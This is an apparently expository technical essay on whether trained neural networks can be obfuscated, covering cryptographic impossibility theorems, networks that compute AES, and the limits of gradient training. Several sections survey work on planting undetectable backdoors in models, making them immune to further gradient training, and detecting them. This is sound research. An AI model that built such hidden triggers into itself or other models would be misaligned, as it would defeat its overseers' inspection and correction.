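With k = 128, D needs about 136 runs of AES. B decrypts 128 bits, using one run for each, and E and Hom need about eight more for their own encryption, decryption and random strings. A network with a separate copy of AES for each run would have about 630 million nonzero weights.

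A more careful design is much smaller. A table with 8 input bits has only 256 possible inputs, so 256 units are enough for all its outputs, including the products by 2 and 3. The cipher then needs about 50,000 units and 0.9 million weights, and the whole counterexample needs about 120 million weights. The software released with *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026) lists 774 million parameters for GPT-2 Large, an early language model, and 7.5 billion for Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024. The counterexample would take up under 2% of Llama, and recent leading models are much larger. The transformer, the standard design for language models, applies the same weights at every position in the text, so it could use one copy of the cipher for all 128 decryptions, reducing the total to roughly 8 million weights.

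Running the cipher is also fast. In the same software's benchmarks, the repaired AES network took 6.18 milliseconds to process the equivalent of 2,048 tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B took 1.79 seconds. So if a trained network lacks the counterexample, the cipher's size and speed are not the reason.

### Shallow networks are no escape

A network has a limited number of layers, so it can contain the counterexample only if the counterexample fits within them. The compact version of AES needs only 19 hidden layers, one for the tables in each of the ten rounds and one for the mixing in nine of them. (Once the key is fixed, XORing with it just flips certain bits, which takes no units.) That count is for one cipher with one key length, and the theoretical question is whether the number of layers has to grow as the keys get longer.

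Barak and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.12 that, if factoring is hard, there is an unobfuscatable family of functions in TC0, the class computed by constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size. A threshold gate compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a set value, so it is a simple kind of neuron. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) note that networks of such units can also reproduce an ordinary circuit, whose gates each have a bounded number of inputs, without increasing its depth. Two ReLU units can replace one threshold gate when the weights and inputs are whole numbers, because for a sum s and a threshold t, ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t) equals 1 if s is at least t and 0 otherwise.

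The proof of Theorem 4.12 goes through the counterexample part by part. The trigger functions only compare the input with a fixed string, which takes very few layers. The depth of D depends almost entirely on its pseudorandom function, which D uses to encrypt, decrypt and generate random strings. Naor and Reingold had already constructed a pseudorandom function in TC0. It is secure if it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Using their function everywhere in D adds only a constant number of layers, so the whole counterexample stays in TC0.

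Barak and colleagues' counterexample is about as complex as a pseudorandom function. They conclude that a class of circuits too weak to contain the counterexample will also lack many functions that cryptographers need. The theorem may not apply to a very weak class, but such a class would exclude many useful programs.

The main impossibility theorem for circuits assumes only that one-way functions exist, while Theorem 4.12 assumes that factoring integers is hard. Shor's algorithm could factor them efficiently on a large quantum computer, and it would also break the alternative assumption that Barak and colleagues mention, the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem. Cryptographers have therefore looked for replacements based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, where finding short vectors appears to be hard even for quantum computers. Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All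 You Need*, traces these lattice-based functions to Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen in 2012, whose constructions include some in TC0 for suitable parameters.

Qian's own construction is in TC0 and is secure against quantum attackers if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient quantum algorithm solves every instance. One fixed choice of parameters, with numbers of modest size, works for any polynomial number of examples. But the construction is a weak pseudorandom function, which looks random only on inputs drawn at random. In Barak and colleagues' construction the querier can choose the inputs, for instance by sending Hom an encrypted bit with a supposedly random string that it chose itself. Qian's function therefore cannot simply replace Naor and Reingold's in Theorem 4.12, though it strengthens the case that TC0 contains functions that are hard to predict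 even for quantum computers.

Transformers with a fixed number of layers can also contain the counterexample to black-box obfuscation. In one pass, a transformer computes weighted sums, products, exponentials and quotients a fixed number of times. Threshold circuits of constant depth can do all of this when the numbers have few enough digits, so a single pass stays within TC0. Most theorists believe that some computations with many sequential steps lie outside TC0, and if so, a single pass cannot perform them. But the counterexample is inside TC0, and a wide enough transformer can run it by gathering the input bits at one position and using its later layers as threshold gates. A model that writes out intermediate tokens before answering makes a new pass for each one, so it can carry out longer computations.

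### Cryptography that researchers have put into weights

Researchers have already designed networks with cryptographic functions in their weights, mostly to study backdoors, which are hidden ways to change a model's output. Goldwasser and colleagues combined an ordinary classifier with a check for digital signatures. The classifier behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, in which case the added part determines the output. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm with query access can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Having the weights doesn't help find such an input either, because the signature check needs only the public key, and producing a valid signature requires the private key.

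Even thorough testing of such a network would therefore not reveal the signature check. With certain lattice-based signatures, the check needs only four layers, so it adds no depth to a classifier that already has at least four. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check from someone who reads the weights. Their network also does not compute a function that defeats obfuscation, because it contains no secret that every working copy would reveal.

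Kalavasis and colleagues showed that such additions can also go undetected by someone who reads the weights, provided the owner obfuscates every network before release. They convert the trained network into a circuit, apply indistinguishability obfuscation (the weaker standard that the impossibility theorem does not rule out), and convert the result back into weights. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no efficient algorithm can tell an honest network from one with a backdoor. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, but the result shows that weights can hold an obfuscated circuit as well as a plain one.

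Further gradient training would not necessarily remove functions like these, even if training would never have produced them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer and a proportional increase in size, so that it computes the same function but the gradient of every loss is zero. Gradient descent then never changes the network's weights.

In all of these constructions, a designer who already knew the function chose the weights to compute it. The constructions prove that networks of ordinary size and depth can contain the counterexample, but they are not evidence that gradient training on natural data would find it. Shamir and colleagues report that attempts to train a network to compute AES from examples have always failed. The networks memorized the examples and could not encrypt anything new.

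## What a narrower class would need in order to escape

If gradient training never produces weights like the hand-built ones, trained networks would be a narrower class than all networks, but that alone would not show that anyone can obfuscate them. The claim that they "escape" the theorem needs an exact meaning, because some versions of it are trivially true and others are almost certainly false.

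### What counts as a class of trained networks

The VBB standard is trivial to meet for one finished network. If a class contains only the network N, an obfuscator can publish N unchanged, because the simulator may contain its own copy of N and can run any attacker on it. Barak and colleagues note that obfuscating ordinary programs is similarly trivial if the program's size counts as a constant. The term "unobfuscatable" therefore applies to families of networks that grow with a security parameter k, the number that sets the length of the secrets, and not to a particular image classifier or language model.

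A trained class has a training recipe for each k, which specifies an architecture, a rule for drawing the starting weights, a training algorithm with its number of steps, and a source of data. The network's size and the number of steps may grow at most polynomially in k. Following the recipe for k produces a random network with distribution T_k, and the trained class is the sequence T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on.

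Natural data has no built-in parameter k. A collection of photographs, for example, has one size, and someone has to choose whether it grows with k by adding photographs, raising their resolution or giving them finer labels. Each choice defines a different class, and an answer for one may not hold for another.

The training recipe also determines what can be secret. If the data and all the random choices were public, a simulator could repeat the training run and get the same network, since training takes only polynomial time. Only something that varies from run to run can be secret, such as the starting weights, the order of the examples or private data. If every run produced the same trigger α and value β, a simulator could have both built in. To defeat obfuscation, training would have to produce the counterexample with secrets that differ between runs and that no querier can guess.

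### Every network or nearly every network

Barak and colleagues' definition requires the simulator to succeed for every circuit in the class. A weaker, average-case version draws the program at random. Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, call it distributional VBB. Applied to a trained class, and leaving out any side information the attacker may have, it requires that for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every efficiently computable yes-or-no property φ,

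| Pr[A(O(N)) = φ(N)] − Pr[S^N(1^k) = φ(N)] | ≤ α(k)

where N comes from T_k and α is again a negligible function. The probabilities now cover the draw of N as well. The obfuscator may fail completely on some networks, as long as training produces them with only negligible probability.

For many trained classes, the every-network version is false simply because training can start at a counterexample and stay there. Starting weights usually come from a bell curve, which gives every setting of the weights some chance, however tiny, of being the starting point. One possible setting is the hand-built counterexample, rewritten by the method of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues so that all its gradients are zero. Plain gradient descent that starts there never changes the weights. If the architecture is large enough, the class therefore contains the whole unobfuscatable family, and no obfuscator works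 for every member.

The average-case version is the one worth asking about, and it ignores such extremely unlikely events. The answer depends on how fast the probability of producing the counterexample shrinks as k grows. The counterexample is no obstacle if this probability falls like 2^−k, but if it falls only like 1/k³, it is not negligible and obfuscation fails, because the attack recovers the secret from every member of the family. Experiments at a single network size cannot distinguish these cases.

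### A missing counterexample does not supply an obfuscator

Even if training almost never produces the known counterexample, an average-case obfuscator for trained networks may not exist. Such an obfuscator would imply that the counterexample is absent, but the counterexample's absence would only remove one proof of impossibility. Another proof might apply, or there might be neither a proof nor an obfuscator. Wichs and Zirdelis describe the question of which classes of programs anyone can even hope to obfuscate under the VBB standard as an open problem.

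Some narrow classes of programs also contain counterexamples. A program is evasive if, for any input fixed in advance, it almost certainly outputs 0. Despite this severe restriction, Wichs and Zirdelis cite a proof that no VBB obfuscator handles all evasive programs when the attacker may have side information. Cryptographers have also tried restricting obfuscation to programs whose outputs look random. According to *Evasive LWE* (2025), one of the teams that proposed a construction also found self-referential classes of such programs for which this kind of obfuscation cannot exist. *Evasive LWE* itself presents attacks on the assumptions behind two of the constructions.

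A smaller class can also be as hard to obfuscate as a large one. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) ask whether an obfuscator for pseudorandom functions alone would be enough, under one standard assumption, to build indistinguishability obfuscation for all programs. If so, anyone who could obfuscate pseudorandom functions would have solved the general problem under that assumption.

Barak and colleagues suggest that restricting a program's form or the function it computes may be more promising than restricting its computing power. "Produced by training" describes a network's history, not its form or function. To build an obfuscator for trained networks, someone would have to find a property that training gives to nearly all of them and that the obfuscator can use.

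### Classes that anyone can learn from queries

A narrower class would escape if its functions could be learned exactly from queries, because obfuscating them would then be trivial. Take a scoring model that multiplies 1,000 inputs by secret weights and adds a constant. Setting all the inputs to zero reveals the constant, and then setting one input at a time to 1 reveals each weight. An obfuscator can simply print the whole formula, since anyone could recover it with 1,001 queries.

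Such an obfuscator doesn't help an owner who wants to stop competitors from copying the model, though, because any customer could make the same queries. Barak and colleagues point out that the learner's new code would also lack any watermark the seller had placed in the original. The procedure does hide details of the original weights that don't affect the outputs, and these may include traces of the training data.

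Exactness matters, but most results in learning theory guarantee only approximate correctness. In the standard model, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an algorithm sees random inputs with the function's answers. With high probability, it must output code that is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of inputs from the same source. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) uses this model to argue that defenders can reconstruct behavior that an attacker planted through training data. They need about d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the VC dimension of the class that contains the planted behavior. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination of 0s and 1s.

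A PAC-learning guarantee does not ensure that the reconstruction contains a function's secret. Functions that output 1 on a single secret input and 0 elsewhere have VC dimension 1, so they count as very easy to learn. But a program that always outputs 0 is almost never wrong on random inputs, so it meets the PAC standard without containing the secret. To recover the secret, the reconstruction would have to use examples that include the secret input.

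A low VC dimension does not guarantee fast learning, either. A family of pseudorandom functions with k-bit keys has at most 2^k members, so its VC dimension is at most k, yet no efficient algorithm can learn it. The algorithm in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* must therefore rely on the theorem's other assumptions to run in polynomial time.

Requiring learnability excludes even some very shallow circuits. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, reports that no efficient PAC learner exists for constant-depth circuits of such gates, under assumptions similar to the hardness of factoring. But evidence that a network is hard to learn from examples doesn't show that it is hard to learn from queries, which can help a great deal. For example, the survey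 lists functions that depend on only about log n of their n inputs as hard to learn from random examples, under another assumption, yet they are easy to learn with queries. The learner flips single bits of randomly chosen inputs to find out which bits matter, then tabulates the function's output for every combination of those bits. There are only polynomially many combinations.

### Functions with known obfuscators

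Obfuscators also exist for some functions that nobody can learn from queries. The oldest example works like a password check, in which the program accepts one secret string and rejects all others, and the published code must not reveal the string. Wichs and Zirdelis list several such classes, each with an obfuscator that is secure only under some unproved assumption:

| Class | What the program tests | Assumption |
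|---|---|---|
| Point functions | Whether the input equals a secret string | Various, including a strong form of the Diffie–Hellman assumption |
| Hyperplane membership | Whether the input lies on a secret hyperplane | A strong form of the Diffie–Hellman assumption |
| Conjunctions | Whether certain input bits have secret values | At first a nonstandard lattice assumption, since 2017 learning with errors |
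| Compute-and-compare programs | Whether a computation on the input gives a secret target | Learning with errors |

Compute-and-compare programs are by far the broadest class. Such a program contains any efficient function f and a target y, and it outputs 1 if f(x) = y and 0 otherwise. An extended version outputs a message z when f(x) = y. With f(x) = x, y = α and z = β, the extended version is exactly the secret-trigger function.

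Under the learning with errors (LWE) assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish random numbers from the product of a secret vector and a public random matrix, modulo some number q, with a small random error added to each entry. Wichs and Zirdelis first write f as a chain of steps, each of which reads one input bit, and replace each step with a pair of matrices. The user multiplies the matrices that match the input bits. For each output bit of f, the product is a hidden matrix times one of two final matrices, depending on the bit's value, plus small noise. The obfuscator picks the final matrices at random, except that the ones matching the bits of y add up to zero. If f(x) = y, the sum of the products over all the output bits is therefore small. Otherwise it is almost certainly large. To cover circuits of any depth, the obfuscator publishes f in encrypted form, lets the user compute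 on the encrypted data, and applies the matrix method only to a short program that decrypts the result and compares it with y.

The security proof requires y to be hard to guess, even for someone who knows f and z. Under that condition, the obfuscated program looks the same as one that a simulator generates from only the sizes involved. The simulator does not need query access because, as the University of Toronto's *Lecture 9* explains for evasive programs in general, it can answer each of its own queries with 0 and almost certainly be right.

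C and D, the two programs in the simplest form of the impossibility proof, both belong to this class. Under the LWE assumption, an obfuscator can hide either one alone, but the proof shows that no obfuscator can hide both together. The condition on the target explains the difference. D's target, β, is hard to guess for someone who knows α, but not for someone who also has a working copy of C.

A function that combines two others can be impossible to obfuscate even when each of the two has an obfuscator. For a network that combines many abilities, a separate obfuscator for each ability would therefore not be enough to obfuscate the whole network.

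These obfuscators would not hide most of what a trained network does. For every class in the table, someone querying a function without inside knowledge almost always gets zero, whereas a useful classifier or language model gives an informative answer to nearly every query. An owner could attach an obfuscated trigger to an ordinary network, but the ordinary part would remain readable.

### The argument over "contrived" counterexamples

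Barak and colleagues defend their "contrived" counterexample by arguing that a class too weak to contain it would also lack much useful cryptography. This argument is weaker for trained networks, because the owner of a model that reads X-rays loses nothing if no network in its class can encrypt.

Goldwasser and Kalai argued in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005) that the problem extends far beyond contrived functions when the attacker has side information, which cryptographers call auxiliary input. In one of their examples, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only messages about travel, and a month later gives him another that decrypts only messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same key, so each is side information about the other, which the simulator should receive as well as the attacker. Similarly, a model's owner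 might release an obfuscated version and then an obfuscated update.

Goldwasser and Kalai distinguish side information that depends on the secret function from side information fixed before anyone draws the function from its class. They prove, without any unproved assumption, that certain "filter" functions have no obfuscator even with the second, more limited kind. A filter function returns the value of another function at x only if the user also submits a solution to a puzzle determined by x. The theorem applies when the puzzles can express any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and the values come from, for example, a pseudorandom function or a secure signature scheme.

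They proved that when side information may depend on the function, at least one of two kinds of program cannot be obfuscated, but they did not determine which. One kind reveals a secret bit to anyone who can solve a public puzzle. The other includes all pseudorandom functions and many encryption and signature schemes.

Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) removed this either-or in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*. Their theorems cover every family of functions with "super-polynomial pseudo-entropy". A random quantity has min-entropy p if none of its values has probability above 2^−p. A family has pseudo-entropy p if, on some polynomial-size set I of inputs, someone could replace the function's answers with a random quantity of min-entropy p and no efficient querier would notice. The pseudo-entropy is super-polynomial if this holds for every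 polynomial p, though the set I may grow with p.

Pseudorandom functions meet the condition easily, since even one-bit answers on a billion inputs look like a billion random bits.

The condition matters because random answers do not fit into short code. Suppose the obfuscated program is m bits long. There are at most 2^m programs of that length, so if the answers on I had min-entropy m + 128, the chance that any such program reproduced them would be at most 2^−128. No efficient querier can tell the real answers from these random ones, so none can compress the real answers into a program of m bits, even though the obfuscated code is such a program.

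The side information uses this difference to protect a secret bit. Witness encryption locks a message to a puzzle so that anyone with a solution can read the message, and nobody can if no solution exists. Here the puzzle is to find a program of at most m bits that gives the right answers on I. An attacker who holds the obfuscated code already has a solution and can read the bit, but a querier cannot, even after looking up every answer on I.

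The second theorem uses side information that does not depend on the secret function. This side information is a program, obfuscated under the indistinguishability standard, that accepts any code of at most m bits, runs it on I, and applies a keyed function to the answers to produce one bit. The program has the same role as D in the original proof, since it takes code as input. But because it is part of the side information, the function under attack does not have to contain it, and a trained network would need only the pseudo-entropy.

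Bitansky and colleagues prove that security against side information is equivalent to having a universal simulator, a single simulator that works for every attacker once it receives the attacker's code. The ordinary definition requires only that some simulator exist for each attacker and does not say how to find it, so an attacker might break the obfuscation in practice without giving anyone a way to break the assumption on which its security rests. An owner who considers this unacceptable needs a universal simulator, so the impossibility results apply in full, even if the side information itself seems contrived.

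However, the examples are still cryptographic. Pseudorandom functions, encryption and signatures are natural to cryptographers, but nobody collects photographs or text to train a network to compute them. Whether the 2014 theorems apply to trained networks depends on whether such networks can have enough pseudo-entropy.

### Could a trained network have enough pseudo-entropy?

A network cannot meet the theorem's condition by memorizing random labels. If its weights take up n bits, it can store at most n bits of random labels, so the true min-entropy of its answers is at most n. The theorem needs pseudo-entropy greater than the length of the obfuscated code, and that code can be much longer than n bits. The network must therefore compute answers that look more random than any it could have stored.

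A network that behaves normally on 99% of inputs and like a pseudorandom function on the other 1% would still qualify, because the set I can lie entirely within that 1%. But its behavior there must stay unpredictable however many queries an efficient observer makes. Most of what people train networks to do seems predictable given enough queries, since networks learn it from examples and an imitator could presumably do the same.

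The last digits of a network's scores are a less obvious candidate. An imitator may correctly predict that the network will give a cat photograph a score of about 0.93 but get the sixth decimal place wrong. The obfuscated code must reproduce that digit, because the definition requires it to compute exactly the same function. No one has proved that such digits look random to every efficient querier, and they do not if someone can reconstruct the network exactly. Rounding the scores would also remove most of this unpredictability.

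Language models can meet the condition through software added after training. A language model outputs probabilities, and a separate program uses them to pick each word at random. Suppose the owner packages the two together and generates the random choices by applying a secret pseudorandom function to the prompt. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that signature schemes that generate their randomness this way have super-polynomial pseudo-entropy, provided that no signature has a probability above one half. The same argument applies to the packaged model on prompts for which no single answer has a probability above one half. If witness encryption exists, no obfuscator could then protect the package against side information. But the pseudo-entropy comes from a key that the owner added, so this does not show that the trained network alone meets the condition.

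What training would have to avoid therefore depends on the definition of obfuscation. Under the original definition, a pseudorandom function inside a network is not known to be an obstacle unless the network also contains something like C and D. If the attacker may have side information, pseudorandom behavior on even a small part of the inputs is an obstacle.

### Backdoor detection and the effect of restricting a class

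Research on backdoors shows how much can depend on the class of functions. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from the class. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class that disagrees with f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender, who can read the function's code, receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

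A defender with unlimited computing time can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The defender relearns the function from a small random sample of its outputs, predicts the output on the suspicious input, and compares that prediction with the function's actual output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. For d = 100 and ε = one in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs keep the chance of error near 0.15%.

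Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the same method then runs in polynomial time. They also construct a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, in a setting where all programs can call a public random function. The class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker in that case starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function, changes its output on the trigger, and obfuscates the result to hide the change.

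Restricting the class to small decision trees can let a defender detect the trigger. A decision tree checks one input bit at each branching point until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose f and f* are trees with at most 1,000 leaves that disagree on at most one in 2^60 uniformly random inputs. On the trigger, at least one of the two trees must reach a leaf 30 or more steps deep, because two shallower leaves would share more inputs than the trees can disagree on. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in f with probability at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. The defender can therefore run the tree once on the suspicious input and raise the alarm if the path is long. This works because the defender can see the tree's structure, and no comparable check is possible for circuits that the attacker has obfuscated.

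Defendability and obfuscatability are different properties, and a class of circuits need not gain both at the same point as it is narrowed. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are defendable. Those circuits include TC0, so if factoring is hard, they contain Barak and colleagues' counterexample to black-box obfuscation.

The game also differs from training because an attacker picks the function. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their construction for circuits, but much more plausible that it would produce a network that is obfuscated in an informal sense, meaning hard for people to understand.

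They offer this as a judgment, without a theorem or experiment to support it. It also concerns a more elaborate construction than Barak and colleagues' counterexample, because training would have to produce the output of a cryptographic obfuscator. The counterexample needs no obfuscator, so any argument that training won't produce it has to rest on how hard its parts are to learn.

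## What theory says gradient training can reach

The counterexample's secret-trigger function C is easy to put into a network by training it to memorize one example that contains both α and β. The program D is harder because it also needs a pseudorandom function f_K with a secret key K. Learning theory gives strong reasons to think that training cannot find such a key from the function's outputs, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether a keyed function could get into a network some other way.

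### Learning a keyed function from examples would break it

Suppose a training procedure receives polynomially many pairs (x, f_K(x)), with random inputs x and one-bit outputs. It produces a network that predicts f_K correctly on 90% of new random inputs. Anyone could then use the procedure to tell f_K from a table filled in at random, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out:

1. Take an unknown function g, which is either f_K for a random key or a truly random table. Ask for its value on as many random inputs as the training procedure needs.
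2. Train a network on these pairs.
3. Ask for g's value on 1,000 new random inputs and count how many of them the network predicts correctly.
4. Answer "pseudorandom" if the count is at least 700, and "random" otherwise.

If g is f_K, the network gets about 900 right. If g is a random table, its values on new inputs are independent of the training data, so the network gets about 500 right, and the chance of 700 or more is less than 1 in 10^34. The whole test runs in polynomial time, so it would break the pseudorandom function. Even a network that is right 51% of the time would be enough, with about a million test inputs instead of a thousand.

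According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Valiant made this observation in the 1984 paper that introduced PAC learning. It holds even for a learner that can choose its own inputs. The argument doesn't depend on how training works internally, so it covers every efficient combination of architecture, optimizer and starting weights, as long as none of them depends on the key. It assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, and for a cipher of fixed size such as AES it shows only that a successful training run would be a new attack on the cipher.

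Natural data contain many outputs of keyed functions, such as the digital signatures and encrypted files on the web. By this argument, training on those outputs will not put the keys into the weights.

### Why gradients barely depend on which parity is the target

Gradient training also fails on some functions that other algorithms learn easily, such as the parity of a secret subset of n input bits. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) points out that slightly more than n random examples are enough to find the subset, because each example gives a linear equation and the learner can solve the system.

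Three input bits are enough to show what goes wrong with gradients. Write +1 for a 0 bit and −1 for a 1 bit, so that the parity of a subset is the product of its entries. Three inputs have eight subsets, so there are eight possible targets, from the constant 1 (the empty subset) to x1·x2·x3. Let h be the target, p(x) the network's output, and ½(p(x) − h(x))² the loss, averaged over the eight inputs. The gradient for any one weight is then the average of

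p(x)·g(x) − h(x)·g(x)

where g(x) is the rate at which p(x) changes with that weight. The first term is the same for all eight targets. Everything the gradient reveals about the target is in the second term, whose average is the correlation between h and g.

Take a hidden unit that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3), and consider the weight that connects it to the output. For this weight, g(x) is the value of the unit. It is 3 when all the inputs are +1, 1 when exactly one input is −1, and 0 otherwise. The correlations are:

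| Target | How many such targets | Correlation with g | Square of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| A single input | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Product of two inputs | 3 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Product of all three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Over the eight targets, the squares add up to 1.5. The average of g² over the eight inputs is also (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8 = 1.5, and the two numbers agree for every possible g. They agree because any two different parities have correlation zero. Their product is itself a parity of at least one input bit, so it equals +1 exactly as often as −1. The eight parities therefore act like perpendicular axes in the eight-dimensional space of functions on these inputs. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components of g along these axes add up to its squared length, which is the average of g².

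So the eight targets share a fixed total, whatever the architecture and current weights. With n inputs, 2^n targets share the total, and each gets a fraction 2^−n of it on average. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves a version for the whole gradient. If the target is drawn at random from a set H of mutually uncorrelated functions, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/|H|, where G² is a bound on the mean squared size of the gradient of the network's output.

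For n = 30, there are about a billion parities, and the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically about 1/33,000 of the gradient's natural scale. Averaging over m random examples leaves an error of about 1/√m on the same scale, so detecting this part takes roughly a billion examples. For n = 60, it takes about 10^18. In the experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, training stopped doing better than chance at around 30 bits.

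The table also shows that parities of few inputs can get more than an equal share. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) give the exact boundary for full gradient descent, which averages over all possible inputs at every step, with a little random noise added to each step. In polynomially many steps, it can learn the parity of a random set of k inputs if and only if k stays bounded as n grows. It cannot learn parities of arbitrary subsets with any network of polynomial size, from any starting weights, even with almost 2^(n/10) steps and noise of variance only 2^(−n/10).

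Pseudorandom functions with different keys must also be nearly uncorrelated. Otherwise a tester could pick its own key, compute the function for that key, and check whether it correlates with the unknown function. So gradients reveal almost nothing about a cipher's key, for the same reason they reveal almost nothing about a random parity.

Abbe and Sandon (2018) believe that typical image and sound tasks are different. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights probably already correlates a little with that pixel, so gradient training can amplify that correlation. This plausibly explains why training works on photographs, but it is a judgment about natural data that they do not prove.

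### A loss surface can have no traps and still be too flat

In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman and colleagues prove that hard targets can exist without bad local minima, at least in a simplified kind of network. A bad local minimum is a point where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse, although much better weights exist elsewhere. Training on parity may therefore fail for some reason other than getting stuck in one.

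Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree applies a map that is linear in each input separately and passes the result towards the root. These networks can compute any formula of logic gates that uses each input at most once. Such formulas include every parity, so gradient descent cannot learn all of the networks' functions in polynomially many steps. Even so, every local minimum is a global minimum with zero loss, provided the weights there have the smallest total squared size of any weights that compute the same function. If the starting weights meet this condition, idealized training with infinitely small steps preserves it. Furman and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

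The difficulty can instead come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but moving in some directions still lowers the loss. For the parity of all n inputs, Furman and colleagues identify a saddle point where moving a small distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With n = 64 and r = 0.1, that bound is 10^−33 times the constant. The surface around the saddle is so flat that gradient descent may take extremely long to leave it.

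The theorem about local minima assumes that the network can represent the target exactly, that the loss is the squared error averaged over all inputs, and that the network is a tree. Furman and colleagues show that bad local minima can appear when these conditions are relaxed arbitrarily. The hard formulas they build also use each input once, while a cipher mixes every input bit into its result many times. The result therefore does not settle whether training can reach a cipher, but it weakens one argument that it could, which is that gradient descent would find any function the network can represent if the loss surface had no bad local minima. Furman and colleagues conjecture that flat saddle points arise for hard targets in general, but prove it only for parity.

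### Specially designed starting weights remove the limits on gradient descent

Limits on what gradient descent can learn depend on its starting weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove that if some efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from random examples, then stochastic gradient descent that updates the weights after every example can learn the class almost as accurately on some network of polynomial size. The starting weights take only polynomial time to construct and do not depend on which function in the class is the target.

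The starting network is in effect a computer that runs on gradient steps. Some parts carry out the learning algorithm's calculations, and their weights are arranged so that training doesn't change them. Other parts make each gradient step change particular weights in a controlled way, so that those weights serve as writable memory. Such a network could learn a parity by storing the examples as equations and then solving them.

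An example the network already predicts correctly produces no update, so the simulated algorithm would receive a skewed selection of examples. Abbe and Sandon avoid this by attaching random bits to each example. Their construction also tolerates a small amount of noise in the weights. A single starting network can imitate a general learner for everything learnable within a chosen polynomial limit on time and examples, so the construction does not need to be tailored to one class of functions.

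The theorem is consistent with the argument about pseudorandom functions, because no efficient algorithm learns them, so there is none for training to imitate. But it does show that gradient descent does not inherently fail on parity. Full gradient descent fails because it averages over all inputs, which mixes the examples together, while a step on one example can preserve that example's details.

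Ordinary training lies between these extremes, since it averages over batches of examples. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show that what it can learn depends on the batch size b and on the rounding of the gradients. Suppose each entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1 and training rounds it to a multiple of ρ. If b is less than 1/(8ρ), gradient descent from suitable starting weights can again imitate any learner that works from examples. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², it can do no more than an algorithm that is given only approximate averages over the data, and such algorithms cannot learn parity. With ρ = 0.01, the first result applies to batches of up to 12 examples, and the second to batches well above 10,000 times log(n). The range between the two is unresolved.

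The distribution of the random starting weights can also affect whether training succeeds. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) considers parities that include all but a fixed number of the n inputs. Stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network can reach perfect accuracy on these parities if each starting weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, up to scaling. If the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution, gradient descent with limited precision and one particular loss function cannot learn parities of this kind.

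Ordinary training doesn't start from the computer that Abbe and Sandon designed, and random weights would form it only with vanishingly small probability. Fine-tuning is harder to assess because it starts from a network that has already been trained extensively, and none of these theorems describes what gradient descent can learn from there.

### A rule that enters through the labels must be learnable

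A theorem from October 2026 does constrain the starting weights and the data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Masahiro Kaneko studies backdoors that fire whenever an input satisfies a hidden rule. He proves that an attacker who can only insert examples into the training data cannot install a rule that nobody else can reconstruct.

The rule is a function V, with V(x) = 1 if x triggers the backdoor. Training counts as poisoning-based if V affects it only through the labels of a polynomial-size sample. The sample's inputs must be drawn independently from the distribution later used to test the backdoor. The architecture, starting weights and random choices must not depend on V.

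Suppose this kind of training installs the backdoor with an error rate of at most ε both on triggers and on other inputs. Then training on the sample and checking whether the backdoor fires on x is an efficient algorithm for learning V with error at most ε, so no poisoning attack can install a V that no efficient algorithm can learn. When an attack succeeds, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training to get an approximate copy of V.

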